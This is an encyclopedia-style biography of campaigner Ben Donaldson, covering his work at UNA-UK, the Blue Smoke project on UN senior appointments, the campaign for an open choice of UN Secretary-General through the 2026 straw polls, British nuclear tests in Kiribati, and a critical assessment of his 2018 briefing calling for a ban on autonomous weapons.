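# Ben Donaldson: campaigner on UN reform and autonomous weapons

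## Donaldson's roles at UNA-UK and afterwards

Ben Donaldson is a campaigner on United Nations reform and arms control. Donaldson worked for the United Nations Association – UK (UNA-UK), a London charity, from 2011 to 2023, and was Head of Campaigns for about the last seven years. Since then Donaldson has been a freelance writer and consultant to non-governmental organisations (NGOs), and a co-editor of Blue Smoke, which tracks who gets the UN's senior jobs. Donaldson is known mainly for two campaigns. The first, 1 for 7 Billion (later 1 for 8 Billion), seeks an open choice of UN Secretary-General, and Donaldson helped to found it in 2014. The second is the British coalition against autonomous weapons, on whose steering committee Donaldson sat. Autonomous weapons, which campaigners call "killer robots", select and attack targets without further human intervention.

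UNA-UK dates from 1945 and exists to build political and financial support for the UN among policymakers, opinion-formers and the public, according to the introduction to CIVICUS's interview with Donaldson, *Civil society has proved itself to be an indispensable ally*. It has individual members, local branches and youth groups across the UK. It is not part of the UN and takes no money from it. Stewart Wood, a Labour peer who became the charity's chair in 2016, told readers of UNA-UK's members' magazine, *New World* (2016), that it had no corporate sponsors either, and asked them for donations. In a later summary, UNA-UK (2023) said that it "builds movements, delivers expert insight, and designs campaigns".

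UNA-UK has a small staff: the magazine listed seven employees in September 2016, and UNA-UK (2019) listed seven again three years later. The lists give titles but not duties, so the best guide to the Head of Campaigns' role is the work itself: running public campaigns, giving members something to do locally, writing briefings, organising open letters and speaking to the press.

### The dated record

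Donaldson joined UNA-UK in the first months of 2011. The staff directory in the spring 2011 issue of UNA-UK's *New World*, which went to press in January, does not list Donaldson. By the summer issue, which closed in mid-April, Donaldson was Communications & Campaigns Officer, one of three people in the policy and advocacy team, and was also helping to research, draft and copy-edit the magazine.

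UNA-UK's *New World* (2013) lists Donaldson in the same post in spring 2013. UNA-UK's coverage of its public event, the UN Forum 2014, lists Donaldson as Communications & Campaigns Manager, so the first promotion came in 2013 or 2014. Donaldson became Head of Campaigns in 2016. That year's first issue of UNA-UK's *New World* (2016) still lists Donaldson as a manager, and the second, whose facts are correct to 12 September, gives the new title.

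The latest dated use of that title is on a June 2023 report about UN appointments. UNA-UK's notice of the report is dated Wednesday 14 June, without a year. The weekday fits 2023, and *Service and Sacrifice* (2023), a Blue Smoke newsletter from that November, mentions "our summer 2023 report" on the same subject. On 30 November 2023, Donaldson (2023) published an article as a "freelance writer and advisor". Donaldson therefore left UNA-UK sometime between the report and the article. The public record gives no exact date or reason.

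Rethinking Security's *Ben Donaldson*, an undated author page, lists Donaldson as a board member of Control Arms, a coalition that campaigns for tighter rules on the arms trade, and a council member of Rethinking Security, a British network of organisations, academics and activists who want security policy to rest on justice and cooperation. The page mentions a government review published in March 2021 and still describes Donaldson as working at UNA-UK, so it was written between then and late 2023. There is no record of when Donaldson joined or left the board or the council.

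### Britain's role in the world, and who gets consulted about it

UNA-UK's main domestic campaign in these years was Keeping Britain Global. It was prompted by a 2015 report from LSE IDEAS, a foreign policy think tank at the London School of Economics, which, as UNA-UK later recalled, had called British foreign policy "adrift". The campaign assessed the UK's performance in policy areas where UNA-UK thought the country could make a useful contribution. In its fundraising appeal *Keeping Britain global!* (2019), the charity also argued that polarised geopolitics was weakening the UN, and that if a leading supporter such as Britain did not defend it, few others would.

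A members' conference on 7 July, probably in 2018, gives a fair idea of how UNA-UK campaigned. It brought together more than 100 of UNA-UK's most active supporters, and Donaldson was among the speakers. Participants chose a policy area, such as UN peacekeeping or "killer robots", spent an hour planning local action with help from policy experts and professional campaigners, and pitched their plan to the room. They could then commit to carrying out their favourite action at home. HuffPost's *Ben Donaldson*, a contributor biography, lists Keeping Britain Global first among the campaigns he worked on. It is unclear how much of the campaign he designed, and UNA-UK's accounts of it describe activities but no changes in government policy.

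The British government reviews its security strategy every few years, and in 2015 it invited the public to comment through an online form. Donaldson coordinated the submissions from UNA-UK's supporters, and did so again for the next review, the Integrated Review of Security, Defence, Development and Foreign Policy, published in 2021. When Paul Flynn (2015), a Labour MP, asked who had responded to the 2015 consultation, the Defence Secretary, Michael Fallon, replied that the government had received more than 2,000 full responses and that officials had considered all of them.

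UNA-UK has given different figures for the share of submissions that came from its outreach. *Written evidence submitted by the United Nations Association*, addressed to a parliamentary committee, puts it at around 10%, a figure UNA-UK repeated when it set out its hopes for the next review. Elsewhere UNA-UK put it at around 15%. Given Fallon's total, these figures imply somewhat over 200 or 300 responses. Either would be a respectable result for an office of seven, though it also shows how few people took part in the consultation as a whole. None of these sources links a passage of the finished strategy to a supporter's submission.

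Donaldson drew on that experience in his most substantial research on British policy, *Open Society, Closed Conversations* (Donaldson and Reeve, 2021). He wrote it with Richard Reeve, the coordinator of Rethinking Security, which published the briefing jointly with UNA-UK on 9 December 2021. The briefing compares the Integrated Review with earlier reviews in how the government consulted the public, outside experts and Parliament. Donaldson and Reeve used the government's published methodologies and answers to Freedom of Information requests. In the title, they used "open society", a phrase repeated in the review, to criticise the government.

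Public outreach had shrunk, with the Integrated Review drawing less than a quarter of the inputs of its 2015 predecessor. Donaldson and Reeve judged that officials had added the consultation as an afterthought and rushed it through in breach of government guidelines. Contact with outside experts had grown by at least half since 2015, but they found the selection ad hoc and tilted towards like-minded institutions, with little room for development, humanitarian and peacebuilding NGOs, groups representing vulnerable communities, or organisations based in the Global South. They also thought the questions put to the public were too narrow for anyone to dispute the underlying approach to security.

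They went further and said the process was conducted in bad faith. Their best evidence was that ministers had settled several of the largest questions outside the review and without external consultation, including the abolition of the Department for International Development and major decisions on defence and aid spending. It is hard to defend a consultation as genuine when it cannot affect the main decisions. But the briefing gives better evidence of what officials did than of why they did it, and haste would explain some of the same facts. The claim that a narrow circle of experts "is highly likely to have entrenched and validated pre-existing assumptions" is also an inference. Both authors had an interest in the conclusion because they worked for organisations that wanted a larger part in such reviews.

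The authors argued that closed policymaking makes strategy less effective as well as less democratic. Governments need public cooperation to deal with threats such as pandemics and climate change, they reasoned, and people who feel shut out of policy are less likely to cooperate.

The briefing was used again in autumn 2022, when the government decided to update the review. UNA-UK cited its finding that external consultation was still inadequate after 13 months of work. Reeve (2022) also referred to the briefing in a letter to the Prime Minister, which ten other organisations signed, including UNA-UK and Saferworld.

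### Nuclear testing in Kiribati

Donaldson worked on nuclear testing in Kiribati at UNA-UK and continued when he went freelance. Between 1957 and 1962, Britain and the United States exploded 33 nuclear devices over Malden Island and Kiritimati (Christmas Island), which were then under British colonial rule and are now part of the Pacific republic of Kiribati. Donaldson co-wrote UNA-UK and Article 36's briefing *Addressing British nuclear tests in Kiribati* (2022) with Elizabeth Minor of Article 36, a British organisation that works to reduce harm from weapons, and the academics Becky Alexis-Martin and Matthew Breay Bolton.

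The briefing gathered what researchers knew about the roughly 500 civilians living on Kiritimati by the end of the tests. Many survivors have health problems consistent with radiation exposure, but nobody had ever carried out a medical study of the local population. The briefing also quoted a 1956 British military report that set the permissible radiation dose for "primitive peoples" about 15 times higher than the international standard.

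Their policy argument relied on the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, in force since 2021. The treaty obliges member states to help victims of nuclear use and testing on their territory and to clean up contaminated land, and it lets states outside the treaty contribute. Britain could therefore offer money, technical help and declassified records without joining, and they asked it to provide all three and to apologise.

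Eighteen months later Donaldson reported from the treaty's second meeting of member states, in New York, for Spoiler Alert, a new online magazine launched by Lex International. Rethinking Security ran a version of the piece on its blog. Kiribati and Kazakhstan had jointly requested compensation and information from nuclear-armed states, and a Foreign Office minister, Leo Docherty, had told Parliament that the UK had "no plans to respond". Docherty maintained that Britain had reviewed the residual contamination and that any necessary clean-up was complete, which the government of Kiribati and survivors of the tests dispute. Donaldson read the refusal as a way to avoid considering the evidence of continuing harm. Docherty's stated reason was that the request was inconsistent with the UK's position on the legacy of the tests. The motive is therefore uncertain, but Docherty's reason does not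 address the evidence.

### Blue Smoke and the UN's senior appointments

Blue Smoke also began inside UNA-UK and continued after Donaldson left. UNA-UK and Strategy for Humanity, a consultancy, formed the working group in 2022, and Plataforma CIPÓ, a Brazilian think tank, is the third member. The Open Society Foundations support the group. Blue Smoke has published a newsletter with PassBlue, a news site that covers the UN, since February 2023. According to Blue Smoke's *About us*, the name refers to how observers used to compare the secretive choice of a Secretary-General to a papal conclave.

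Blue Smoke's basic work is collecting information about UN vacancies in one place, including timetables, rumoured candidates and pressure from governments. The UN publishes little about many of these posts, and what it does publish is scattered. The first issue, *It would be useless to suggest a non-American* (2023), reported that the last five heads of the World Food Programme had been American and that another American, Cindy McCain, was the clear frontrunner, although the UN had advertised the job worldwide. That November, the editors explained that the post of UN envoy to Cyprus had been empty for two years because Türkiye had turned down a former Australian foreign minister, on the ground that citizens of Commonwealth countries might favour Cyprus, a fellow member.

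The project takes no position on individual candidates but does press for rules. Donaldson's June 2023 report made ten proposals to the General Assembly, most of them about the Secretary-General. A broader one was that no one should succeed a compatriot in a senior UN post, and that the Secretary-General should publish an explanation whenever this happens. The principle was already in a General Assembly resolution, but the duty to explain was new. In October 2023 Blue Smoke (2023) sent António Guterres, the Secretary-General, a statement of principles for senior appointments, which more than 40 NGOs had signed by the following month. The newsletter was less diplomatic. Blue Smoke's *Sounding the Alarm* (2023) attacked the "stranglehold" of the Security Council's five permanent members on top jobs and conceded that the project had damaged some relationships.

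One objection is that publicity will make appointments more political. Blue Smoke's editors reply that governments already lobby hard for their nationals, and that secrecy only leaves this pressure unchecked. Their reply is persuasive about the present system, but it doesn't show that publicity would make governments lobby less, and the appointment on which Donaldson campaigned hardest is a discouraging example.

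The job is emergency relief coordinator, the head of the UN's humanitarian office. When it fell vacant in 2021, UNA-UK organised an open letter from 50 former diplomats, parliamentarians and civil society leaders, urging Prime Minister Boris Johnson to support an open contest. Guterres reportedly passed over the British government's favourite, Nick Dyer, but chose another Briton, Martin Griffiths. UNA-UK noted that the decision followed public challenges from the humanitarian sector, but had no proof that the challenges caused the decision.

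After Griffiths announced in March 2024 that he would leave, Donaldson made the case again in *It's time to end the UK monopoly on UN humanitarian affairs*, an opinion piece for Devex, a news site on international development. Five British nationals in a row had led the UN's humanitarian work, and Donaldson wanted Guterres to choose the next coordinator on merit. The piece argued that lives in Gaza, Sudan and Ukraine depended on the appointment, which Guterres had about six weeks to make. Blue Smoke's *One Rule for Them, One Rule for Us* (2024) reported that UNA-UK and another NGO, the Foundation for Global Governance and Sustainability, sent Guterres a letter from more than 60 former UN officials, humanitarian experts and civil society leaders. Donaldson also said in Devex's *The UN's big power job monopoly* that a "vast global talent pool" was locked out of such posts. The same article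 judged a non-British choice unlikely, though it suggested that a change of government in London might leave Guterres freer to pick a preferred candidate. Guterres appointed Tom Fletcher, a former British ambassador and the sixth Briton in a row. UNA-UK then turned to asking Britain for openness in the contest for the next Secretary-General.

Little detail is available about Donaldson's other work since 2023. Just Security's *Ben Donaldson*, an undated biography on a US-based law and policy site, describes him as a consultant to NGOs that deal with the UN. It lists among his projects a push for transparency in the UN's counter-terrorism programmes and his continuing involvement in 1 for 8 Billion. Devex's *Ben Donaldson* adds that he advises NGOs on arms control and disarmament.

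## Campaigning for an open choice of UN Secretary-General

The Secretary-General heads the UN's staff, mediates between governments and speaks for the organisation. Under Article 97 of the UN Charter, the General Assembly, where all 193 member states have a vote, appoints the Secretary-General on the Security Council's recommendation. Five of the Council's 15 members (Britain, China, France, Russia and the United States) are permanent and can each veto a candidate. The other ten are elected for two-year terms. A candidate needs nine votes and no veto, so even one backed by all five permanent members needs the votes of four elected members.

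Article 97 of the UN Charter does not limit the Security Council to recommending one candidate. The General Assembly itself gave up the choice between candidates in 1946, when it passed a resolution calling a single candidate desirable, as the research organisation Security Council Report explains in *The UN Secretary-General Selection and Appointment Process* (2017). Since then the Assembly has in effect been able only to accept or reject the Council's candidate.

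The Council narrows the field through straw polls, which are informal secret votes. Each member marks every candidate "encourage", "discourage" or "no opinion". In later rounds the permanent members use ballots of a different colour, so a "discourage" from one of them warns of a possible veto without showing which country cast it. The Council does not publish the results. After one poll in August 2026 it kept no official record and destroyed the ballots, according to The National's *Security Council holds second secret straw poll for next UN chief* (2026).

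Campaigners called the old practice secretive because almost all of it happened in private. UNA-UK's *1 for 7 Billion campaign launch* complained that the process had no timetable, formal criteria or proper scrutiny of candidates, and that governments sought promises of senior UN jobs in return for their support. No woman had ever held the post. UNA-UK has also said that five countries make the choice, which overlooks the elected Council members' votes. The Procedure of the UN Security Council, a specialist reference site on the Council's working methods, supports the complaint about secrecy, noting that for decades Council members deliberated without the wider UN membership and revealed nothing until they announced a name.

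### The first campaign, 2013 to 2016

UNA-UK began pressing for a fairer process for choosing the Secretary-General in 2013, and in November 2014 it and its partners publicly launched an international coalition, 1 for 7 Billion, named after the world's population. UNA-UK gives both years as the campaign's starting date. The coalition still used that name in June 2021, when Natalie Samarasinghe, one of its leaders, wrote *The road to the 2026 UN secretary-general race begins now* for Devex. It had become 1 for 8 Billion by the time it sent the UN its proposals for the Pact for the Future, which member states adopted in September 2024.

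According to UNA-UK's *Transforming one of the most important recruitment processes in the world*, the first of the campaign's two tracks was to turn the British government from a supporter of the status quo into an advocate of reform inside the Council. In 2013 and 2014 ministers showed little interest and said that agreement mattered more than transparency. UNA-UK, which says it was the only British organisation working on the issue, gave friendly parliamentarians questions and briefings and organised letters and local action by its supporters. In January 2015 the government declared its support for more transparency. That spring UNA-UK arranged for parliamentarians to meet Matthew Rycroft, Britain's incoming ambassador to the UN. A month later Rycroft called for reform in his first General Assembly speech, and spoke of a job "affecting the lives of seven billion people".

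The second track was the coalition. Its launch partners included Amnesty International, Avaaz, CIVICUS and the World Federation of United Nations Associations, and by 2016 it had more than 750 member organisations. It began with a letter to every UN member state, and also placed a spoof job advertisement in *The Economist* that listed friends in high places as a requirement and backbone as "discouraged". The campaign's main work was lobbying the Assembly working group that drafts a regular resolution on the Assembly's own procedures, and publishing a map of which governments supported or blocked the campaign's proposals. It concentrated on two blocs: the Accountability, Coherence and Transparency (ACT) group of some 25 small and mid-sized states, and the Non-Aligned Movement of about 120 mostly developing countries.

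The campaign began two years ahead of the selection because, according to its launch statement, campaigners had started too late when they tried to change the 2006 selection. The Assembly adopted resolution 69/321 on 11 September 2015. It called for the presidents of the Assembly and the Council to invite candidates in a joint letter and circulate information about them, listed broad selection criteria, and committed the Assembly to holding its own meetings with the candidates. None of these changes required amending the Charter.

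Nine candidates appeared at the first public hearings, from 12 to 14 April 2016, and together answered some 800 questions, according to *How did they fare?* (Samarasinghe, 2016). Between April and July UNA-UK held three large public debates in London and New York, in which most of the candidates took part. Thirteen people eventually stood, seven of them women. António Guterres, a former prime minister of Portugal, led all six straw polls, and the Assembly appointed him on 13 October.

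### Which reforms the campaign won

The coalition had asked for ten reforms. 1 for 8 Billion's *Ten reforms* claims progress on five of them, all marked as partly achieved. The table compares the demands with what happened in 2015 and 2016.

| What the campaign asked for | What happened |
|---|---|
| An advertised post, with nominations from governments, parliaments and civil society by a closing date | The two presidents invited nominations, but only from governments and with no closing date |
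| Published selection criteria | The resolution listed broad criteria |
| A public timetable | The joint letter said that selection would begin by the end of July, but set no end date |
| A published list of candidates, with their CVs | The UN published names and CVs as nominations arrived |
| Regular public updates from both presidents | Partly achieved; the straw polls stayed secret |
| A manifesto from each candidate, with a commitment to appoint senior officials on merit | Every candidate published a vision statement |
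| Open sessions with candidates | The Assembly held public hearings |
| No promises of senior jobs to governments | Not addressed |
| Two or more candidates for the Assembly to choose from | Refused |
| A single term of seven years | Refused |

The last three would have reduced the permanent members' influence most. If the Assembly received two names, it could choose between them, and a Secretary-General who cannot stand again has no need to court the governments that control reappointment. Security Council Report's account of the negotiations shows how the two structural reforms failed. Non-Aligned countries pushed for several candidates, which Russia and the United States firmly opposed. Liechtenstein, with Costa Rica and others, proposed the single seven-year term. Many states were willing to keep discussing it, but others objected, and the negotiators wanted a text that everyone would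 accept. Consensus made the resolution harder for the permanent members to disown afterwards, but it also gave opponents a say over how far the text went.

A 2016 article in The Conversation, *The unfinished reform of selecting the United Nations secretary general*, concluded that these two refusals had "effectively nullified" all the other innovations. That conclusion is too strong if the hearings changed even a few Council members' minds. The Assembly gained a way to question candidates but no new power to choose among them.

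### Who deserves the credit

UNA-UK says the campaign is widely credited as a major factor in the reform, and publishes testimonials. Mogens Lykketoft, the Danish president of the Assembly in 2015–16, called the campaign "instrumental" in securing the resolution. The British government wrote in 2017 that civil society had played an important role, and named 1 for 7 Billion. UNA-UK chose these quotations, so an outside account is better evidence of the campaign's influence.

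Security Council Report interviewed people from the Council, the Assembly and civil society, and attributed the change to a strong civil society campaign and to Assembly members' frustration after years without progress on reforming the Council itself. It said that Costa Rica and Estonia (acting for the ACT group), Croatia (as co-chair of the working group) and a strong Assembly president also played key parts. The Elders, a group of former leaders, had been campaigning too. Meena Syed, an adviser to the Assembly president, credited "timely groundwork" by 1 for 7 Billion, the Elders and others. These accounts support the campaign's claim to have been a major factor, but do not show that it was the only or decisive one.

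UNA-UK's claim about Britain is plausible but harder to check. Britain was the first permanent member to support significant change, and it later drafted the joint letter inviting candidates. UNA-UK lobbied the government before it changed its position, and ministers faced little other domestic pressure. But the outside account does not explain why Britain changed its position, and in 2017 the government paid tribute to the campaign's part in the wider reform rather than its influence on British policy.

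The boldest claim for the new process is that it decided the choice of Guterres. Samantha Power, then the US ambassador, said that the hearings had informed the Council's thinking from the start. East European states claimed it was their region's turn and supplied nine of the 13 candidates, so Guterres's win suggests that performance counted for something. But opposition from permanent members could also explain the result. In the final straw poll, at least two of them opposed each of the leading East Europeans, and none opposed Guterres. The Council's voting methods had hardly changed.

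Donaldson's contribution is difficult to separate from that of colleagues. Donaldson and Samarasinghe are both named as co-founders. Samarasinghe, then UNA-UK's executive director, sat on the coalition's steering committee and publicly analysed the hearings for it. Yvonne Terlingen, another campaigner, wrote an insider's history, *A Better Process, a Stronger UN Secretary-General* (2017). Donaldson was running UNA-UK's communications and campaigns then, so the public side of the work was part of the job. But UNA-UK credits the organisation throughout its account, and there is no record of who devised the advertisement, lobbied which government or drafted the ten reforms.

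### The second campaign and the 2026 race

Donaldson's role is much clearer in the second campaign, 1 for 8 Billion. Its submission to the UN on the Pact for the Future names Donaldson as its coordinator and contact. Its press page directs media enquiries to Donaldson, who also spoke for the campaign to Devex in July 2025. The coalition has a steering committee, and several other people speak for it publicly. One of them, Gabriela Keseberg Dávalos, joined Donaldson in May 2025 to discuss Bolivia's attempt to nominate a candidate before the race had opened.

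The submission repeated some of the old demands, including two or more candidates and no deals over jobs. It also asked for financial disclosures, a protocol in case a Secretary-General cannot finish a term, and an end to secret straw polls. Its most contentious request was that governments nominate only women. In 2014 the campaign had encouraged equality and diversity, but its main principle was that the best person should get the job regardless of nationality. Limiting the field to women is hard to reconcile with that principle, but so is the fact that no woman has held the post in eight decades.

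The Assembly revised the rules in resolution 79/327 of 5 September 2025, which required candidates to disclose their finances when nominated, as the campaign had asked. Most member states had also supported letting the Assembly hold its own straw poll, but the final text left this out, according to 1 for 8 Billion's *UN Security Council conducts first straw poll* (2026). The campaign then looked for other ways for the Assembly to express a view, such as governments adding their names as co-nominators of a candidate, which the UN would record on its website.

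The idea of a single term also gained supporters. Ban Ki-moon, Guterres's predecessor, called for one in December 2025, as Massoud (2025) reported in *Ban Ki-moon calls for single seven-year term for next UN chief*. Michelle Bachelet, a former president of Chile who was then a candidate, backed a single term at a civil society event in London.

### Integrity pledges and "Backroom Deals"

The Assembly had never banned candidates from making promises to governments, so the campaign drew up *Principles for Integrity in UN Secretary-General Campaigns* and asked each candidate to commit to them. Bachelet, María Fernanda Espinosa of Ecuador and Rebeca Grynspan of Costa Rica agreed at a public event in London. In June 2026 Denmark, speaking for the ACT group at an official UN hearing, asked Carolyn Rodrigues Birkett of Guyana to make the same commitment, and she agreed too. These pledges are weak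 because the bargaining they are meant to prevent happens in private and the campaign cannot enforce them.

The campaign's report "Backroom Deals", published on 24 June 2026, drew on the experience of former candidates to examine how powerful countries try to extract promises from candidates in exchange for support. Donaldson had worked on the same problem through Blue Smoke. On 3 July, campaign representatives briefed the ACT group's ambassadors on the report. 1 for 8 Billion (2026) records the briefing but no commitment from the governments that attended.

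Uganda nominated Olara Otunnu, a former UN under-secretary-general, on 24 July, six days before the first straw poll. The Council included him on the ballot although he, unlike the other candidates, had not appeared before the Assembly. The campaign wrote to both presidents asking for the same process for every candidate, and warned that last-minute candidates might escape scrutiny in future. Two more candidates entered in October, months after the main hearings.

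On 24 September, after three inconclusive polls, the campaign published a briefing that used historical precedents to compare what could happen if the Council failed to agree on anyone. The UN faced such a deadlock in 1950, when the Soviet Union vetoed a second term for Trygve Lie, the first Secretary-General. The Assembly then extended Lie's time in office.

### The straw polls

The Council held nine polls from 30 July to 20 November without settling on a candidate. A tenth followed on 30 November. Grynspan, who heads the UN's trade and development body, led in every round but the second. The figures were leaked and are listed in the order encourage, discourage, no opinion.

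| Poll (2026) | Grynspan | Permanent members against Grynspan | Nearest rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: 30 July | 10–1–4 | Not shown | Rodrigues Birkett, 9–2–4 |
| 2: 21 August | 7–4–4 | Not shown | Rodrigues Birkett (ahead), 8–3–4 |
| 3: 18 September | 9–5–1 | Not shown | Rodrigues Birkett, 8–6–1 |
| 4: 29 September | 10–3–2 | Not shown | Rodrigues Birkett, 8–6–1 |
| 5: 7 October | 9–6–0 | Not shown | Rafael Grossi, 6–7–2 |
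| 6: 16 October | 9–5–1 | 2 | Rodrigues Birkett and Grossi, 8–6–1 each |
| 7: 30 October | 11–4–0 | Not shown | Grossi, 9–4–2 |
| 8: 5 November | 12–3–0 | Not shown | Grossi, 9–4–2 |
| 9: 20 November | 10–4–1 | 2 | Grossi, 8–6–1 |
| 10: 30 November | 11–4–0 | 2 | Lana Nusseibeh, 8–5–2 |

Grynspan had the nine votes needed in nine of the ten polls, but the veto stood in the way. It became visible only when the Council used coloured ballots, in the sixth, ninth and tenth rounds. The Council went back to plain ballots for the seventh and eighth because new candidates had joined, as Xinhua explained in *Security Council holds 8th straw poll on candidates for next UN chief* (2026). Grynspan's best total, in the eighth poll, therefore did not show whether the two permanent members had changed their minds, and the ninth poll showed that two still objected.

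The campaign wanted to abolish secret polls, but while the polls continued it published their leaked results, which journalists used. Xinhua's *UN Security Council holds 3rd straw poll on secretary-general candidates* (2026) cited 1 for 8 Billion as the source of its figures. The campaign warns on its results page that it cannot guarantee the results are accurate.

The campaign made at least one clear mistake in its poll summaries. Its summary of the seventh poll gave Grynspan no "discourage" votes and took this to mean that nobody opposed the recommendation, although the headline said that opposition remained. Its summary of the eighth said that Grynspan had reduced the number to three, which contradicts the earlier zero. The full results show four "discourage" votes in the seventh poll, as does Xinhua's *UN Security Council holds 7th straw poll on secretary-general candidates* (2026). Grynspan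 had no "no opinion" votes in that round, so the writer may have misread a column. Both summaries carry Donaldson's byline, but so does everything else on the campaign's news page, including the introduction to a colleague's first-hand report, so the byline may only show who posted the item.

Grynspan kept her lead in the tenth poll, but Nusseibeh gained ground. Nusseibeh, a diplomat from the United Arab Emirates who had entered only on 21 October, was now opposed by one permanent member instead of three. That was the fewest for any candidate, as Al-Monitor noted in *Grynspan leads latest straw poll for UN chief* (2026), though she was still one vote short of nine. Espinosa withdrew the next day to help the Council reach consensus, leaving seven candidates. Farge and Brunnstrom (2026) wrote in *Ecuador's Espinosa quits UN chief race as Nusseibeh gains ground* that the Council had a month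 left to decide. Guterres's term ends on 31 December.

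## The 2018 case for a ban on autonomous weapons

UNA-UK says it has belonged to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots from the beginning. A group of NGOs launched the coalition in London in April 2013 to seek a treaty banning fully autonomous weapons before any army had them. Some of these NGOs had already helped to win bans on landmines, cluster munitions and blinding lasers. Human Rights Watch (2013), the campaign's first coordinator, wanted a ban before investment and new military doctrine made the weapons impossible to stop.

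Donaldson was involved by April 2015. That month, five British members of the campaign wrote to the Foreign Secretary, Philip Hammond, asking the government to support "meaningful human control over individual attacks" and to combine its scattered statements into a single policy. The letter, reproduced in Article 36's *UK should be at the forefront of international discussions to stop killer* (2015), gives the campaign's address as care of Donaldson, although Samarasinghe signed for UNA-UK.

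*Killer robots* (Donaldson, Carver and Allde, 2018) gives the fullest account of Donaldson's published views on autonomous weapons. UNA-UK issued the nine-page briefing in September 2018. It does not separate Donaldson's views from those of his co-authors, Fred Carver and Ellen Allde.

### How the CCW works

The authors were writing ahead of November 2018, when the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) were to decide what to do next about autonomous weapons. The CCW is a UN treaty, in force since 1983, with separate protocols that ban or restrict particular weapons. It had 125 member states in 2018. They held three informal meetings on autonomous weapons from 2014 and then set up a Group of Governmental Experts, which first met in November 2017. In April 2018, 84 countries attended its second meeting, according to Wareham (2018), in *Report on Activities*.

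The CCW works by consensus, so a few governments can block the rest. Donaldson and colleagues reported that most states at the August 2018 meeting wanted to start negotiating new law, but that a handful with advanced military hardware refused. They named Australia, Israel, Russia, South Korea and the United States as the strongest opponents. Britain also declined to start negotiations. The meeting could recommend only more discussion.

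### The argument and the objections to it

The three authors took their definition of autonomous weapons from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). It depends on whether a human intervenes in a weapon's "critical functions" of selecting and attacking targets. Selecting includes searching for, detecting, identifying and tracking them. The definition covers some weapons already in use, as ICRC (2016) acknowledged.

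The briefing nevertheless said killer robots would "soon be a reality". It could say this because it added a second condition, that the weapon operates without meaningful human control. It never explained how much control is meaningful, which is a serious gap because the phrase has to separate the weapons it proposed to ban from those that armies already had.

Their legal argument rested on two rules of international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war. Distinction requires attackers to tell lawful targets from unlawful ones. Proportionality forbids an attack if the civilian losses would be excessive compared with the "concrete and direct military advantage". Both rules call for judgement, because whether someone is a lawful target often depends on behaviour, such as whether a soldier has surrendered, and weighing civilian deaths against a military gain is a moral decision as well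 as an operational one. Donaldson and colleagues saw a strong risk that machines would be able to kill before they could make such judgements.

They first called it "unclear" how far a machine could make such judgements, which is all their evidence supports. By the end of the same page, they had overstated the point by referring to killer robots' "apparent inability" to comply with the law.

The British government accepted the stronger statement and drew the opposite conclusion. In a letter to UNA-UK and Article 36, the Counter Proliferation & Arms Control Centre (2017), a government office, argued that autonomous weapons could not satisfy the rules on proportionality and discrimination. They were therefore very likely to be illegal already, and existing law was enough. (The briefing quotes this letter, but puts "killer robots" inside the quotation marks where the original had "LAWS", for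 lethal autonomous weapons systems.)

This objection works only if governments read the law in the same way. UNA-UK replied on its campaign page *Killer robots* that they do not. The Ministry of Defence supports UNA-UK on this point in *Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2017), the military doctrine at the centre of the dispute over definitions, where it acknowledges in a footnote that other states interpret international law differently. States must also check that new weapons are lawful, but each does so for itself. A treaty would give governments a common rule to argue from, though it wouldn't end their disagreements.

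The authors also worried about accountability. If an autonomous weapon killed unlawfully, the people who deployed it, programmed it and supplied its information could each blame another, or blame the machine, and everyone might escape justice. Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic had made much the same argument in 2012. Ministry of Defence doctrine was that responsibility may lie with the government, the chain of command and the last person to authorise the activity. The ministry did not support a ban, but it accepted much of the campaigners' concern. It acknowledged that its position assumes a system will behave predictably once it has its orders, and that this assumption becomes "problematical" as systems grow more complex and operate for longer. It concluded that, on long missions in complex settings, whoever holds legal responsibility would have to keep supervising.

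Donaldson and colleagues cited the CCW's 1995 protocol on blinding lasers, which prohibited a weapon before anyone had fully developed it, as evidence that a ban could work. They also cited the treaties on mines and on chemical and biological weapons. They conceded that such bans had not entirely stopped the use of these weapons, but maintained, without giving a source, that stigma and the fear of an international response had "dramatically reduced" it. The laser protocol is good evidence that CCW members can act early. It is less useful for deciding what to prohibit, because a blinding laser has one distinctive effect, whereas missiles, guns and aircraft could all have autonomous functions.

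Kathleen McKendrick, a British Army major and visiting fellow at the think tank Chatham House, raised that difficulty in the World Economic Forum's *Banning autonomous weapons is not the answer*. McKendrick pointed out that people can lose control of a weapon in several ways. Simple automation can be misused, as when a heat sensor triggers a machine gun. An operator can have too much information and too little time, and a drone crew can feel detached from its own decisions. McKendrick thought the UN talks needed to be much more specific about which risks they were considering. The briefing acknowledged that nobody had agreed on definitions and left negotiators to produce them. Treaties are usually written this way, but it meant asking governments to support a ban before anyone knew exactly what it would cover.

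McKendrick also considered a ban the wrong tool, arguing that well-designed automation under human control can help armed forces to obey the law, and that states that develop weapons responsibly already have many controls on buying and using them. UNA-UK reported that the government later similarly told the British campaigners that a treaty which hampered legitimate technology would be "counterproductive". Campaigners reasonably argued, in a letter that Donaldson signed in April 2018, that requiring human control would not exclude AI or autonomous functions from the armed forces altogether. Even good national controls also do nothing to restrain less careful states.

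### Britain's definition

The Ministry of Defence doctrine, dated August 2017, distinguished between automated and autonomous systems. An automated system responds to its sensors by following rules that people have set in advance, so anyone who knows the rules can predict what it will do. An autonomous system "is capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction". It can choose between courses of action without depending on human oversight, and its individual actions may be unpredictable. According to the doctrine, no such weapon existed or was likely to exist for many years, if ever, and Britain had no intention of developing one.

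The Harop, made by Israel Aerospace Industries, combines a drone with a missile. Donaldson and colleagues quoted the manufacturer's claim that it "searches, finds, identifies, attacks and destroys targets". On that description, a Harop operating without human intervention meets the ICRC's definition of an autonomous weapon. Under the British definition, which requires a weapon to understand a commander's intent, it would probably count as automated because it can find a target without that understanding.

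One weakness of the example is that the description comes from sales material and does not establish whether a person approves each attack. According to the doctrine itself, manufacturers often use "autonomous" for systems that the UK would call automated. Phalanx, a defensive gun system that entered service in 1980, is a stronger example. Sari (2026) describes it as searching for and detecting threats autonomously. The ministry classed it as automated, even though it has automatic modes for destroying incoming rockets when a human would be too slow. Phalanx is also awkward for campaigners, because a ban based on the ICRC's definition alone could cover it.

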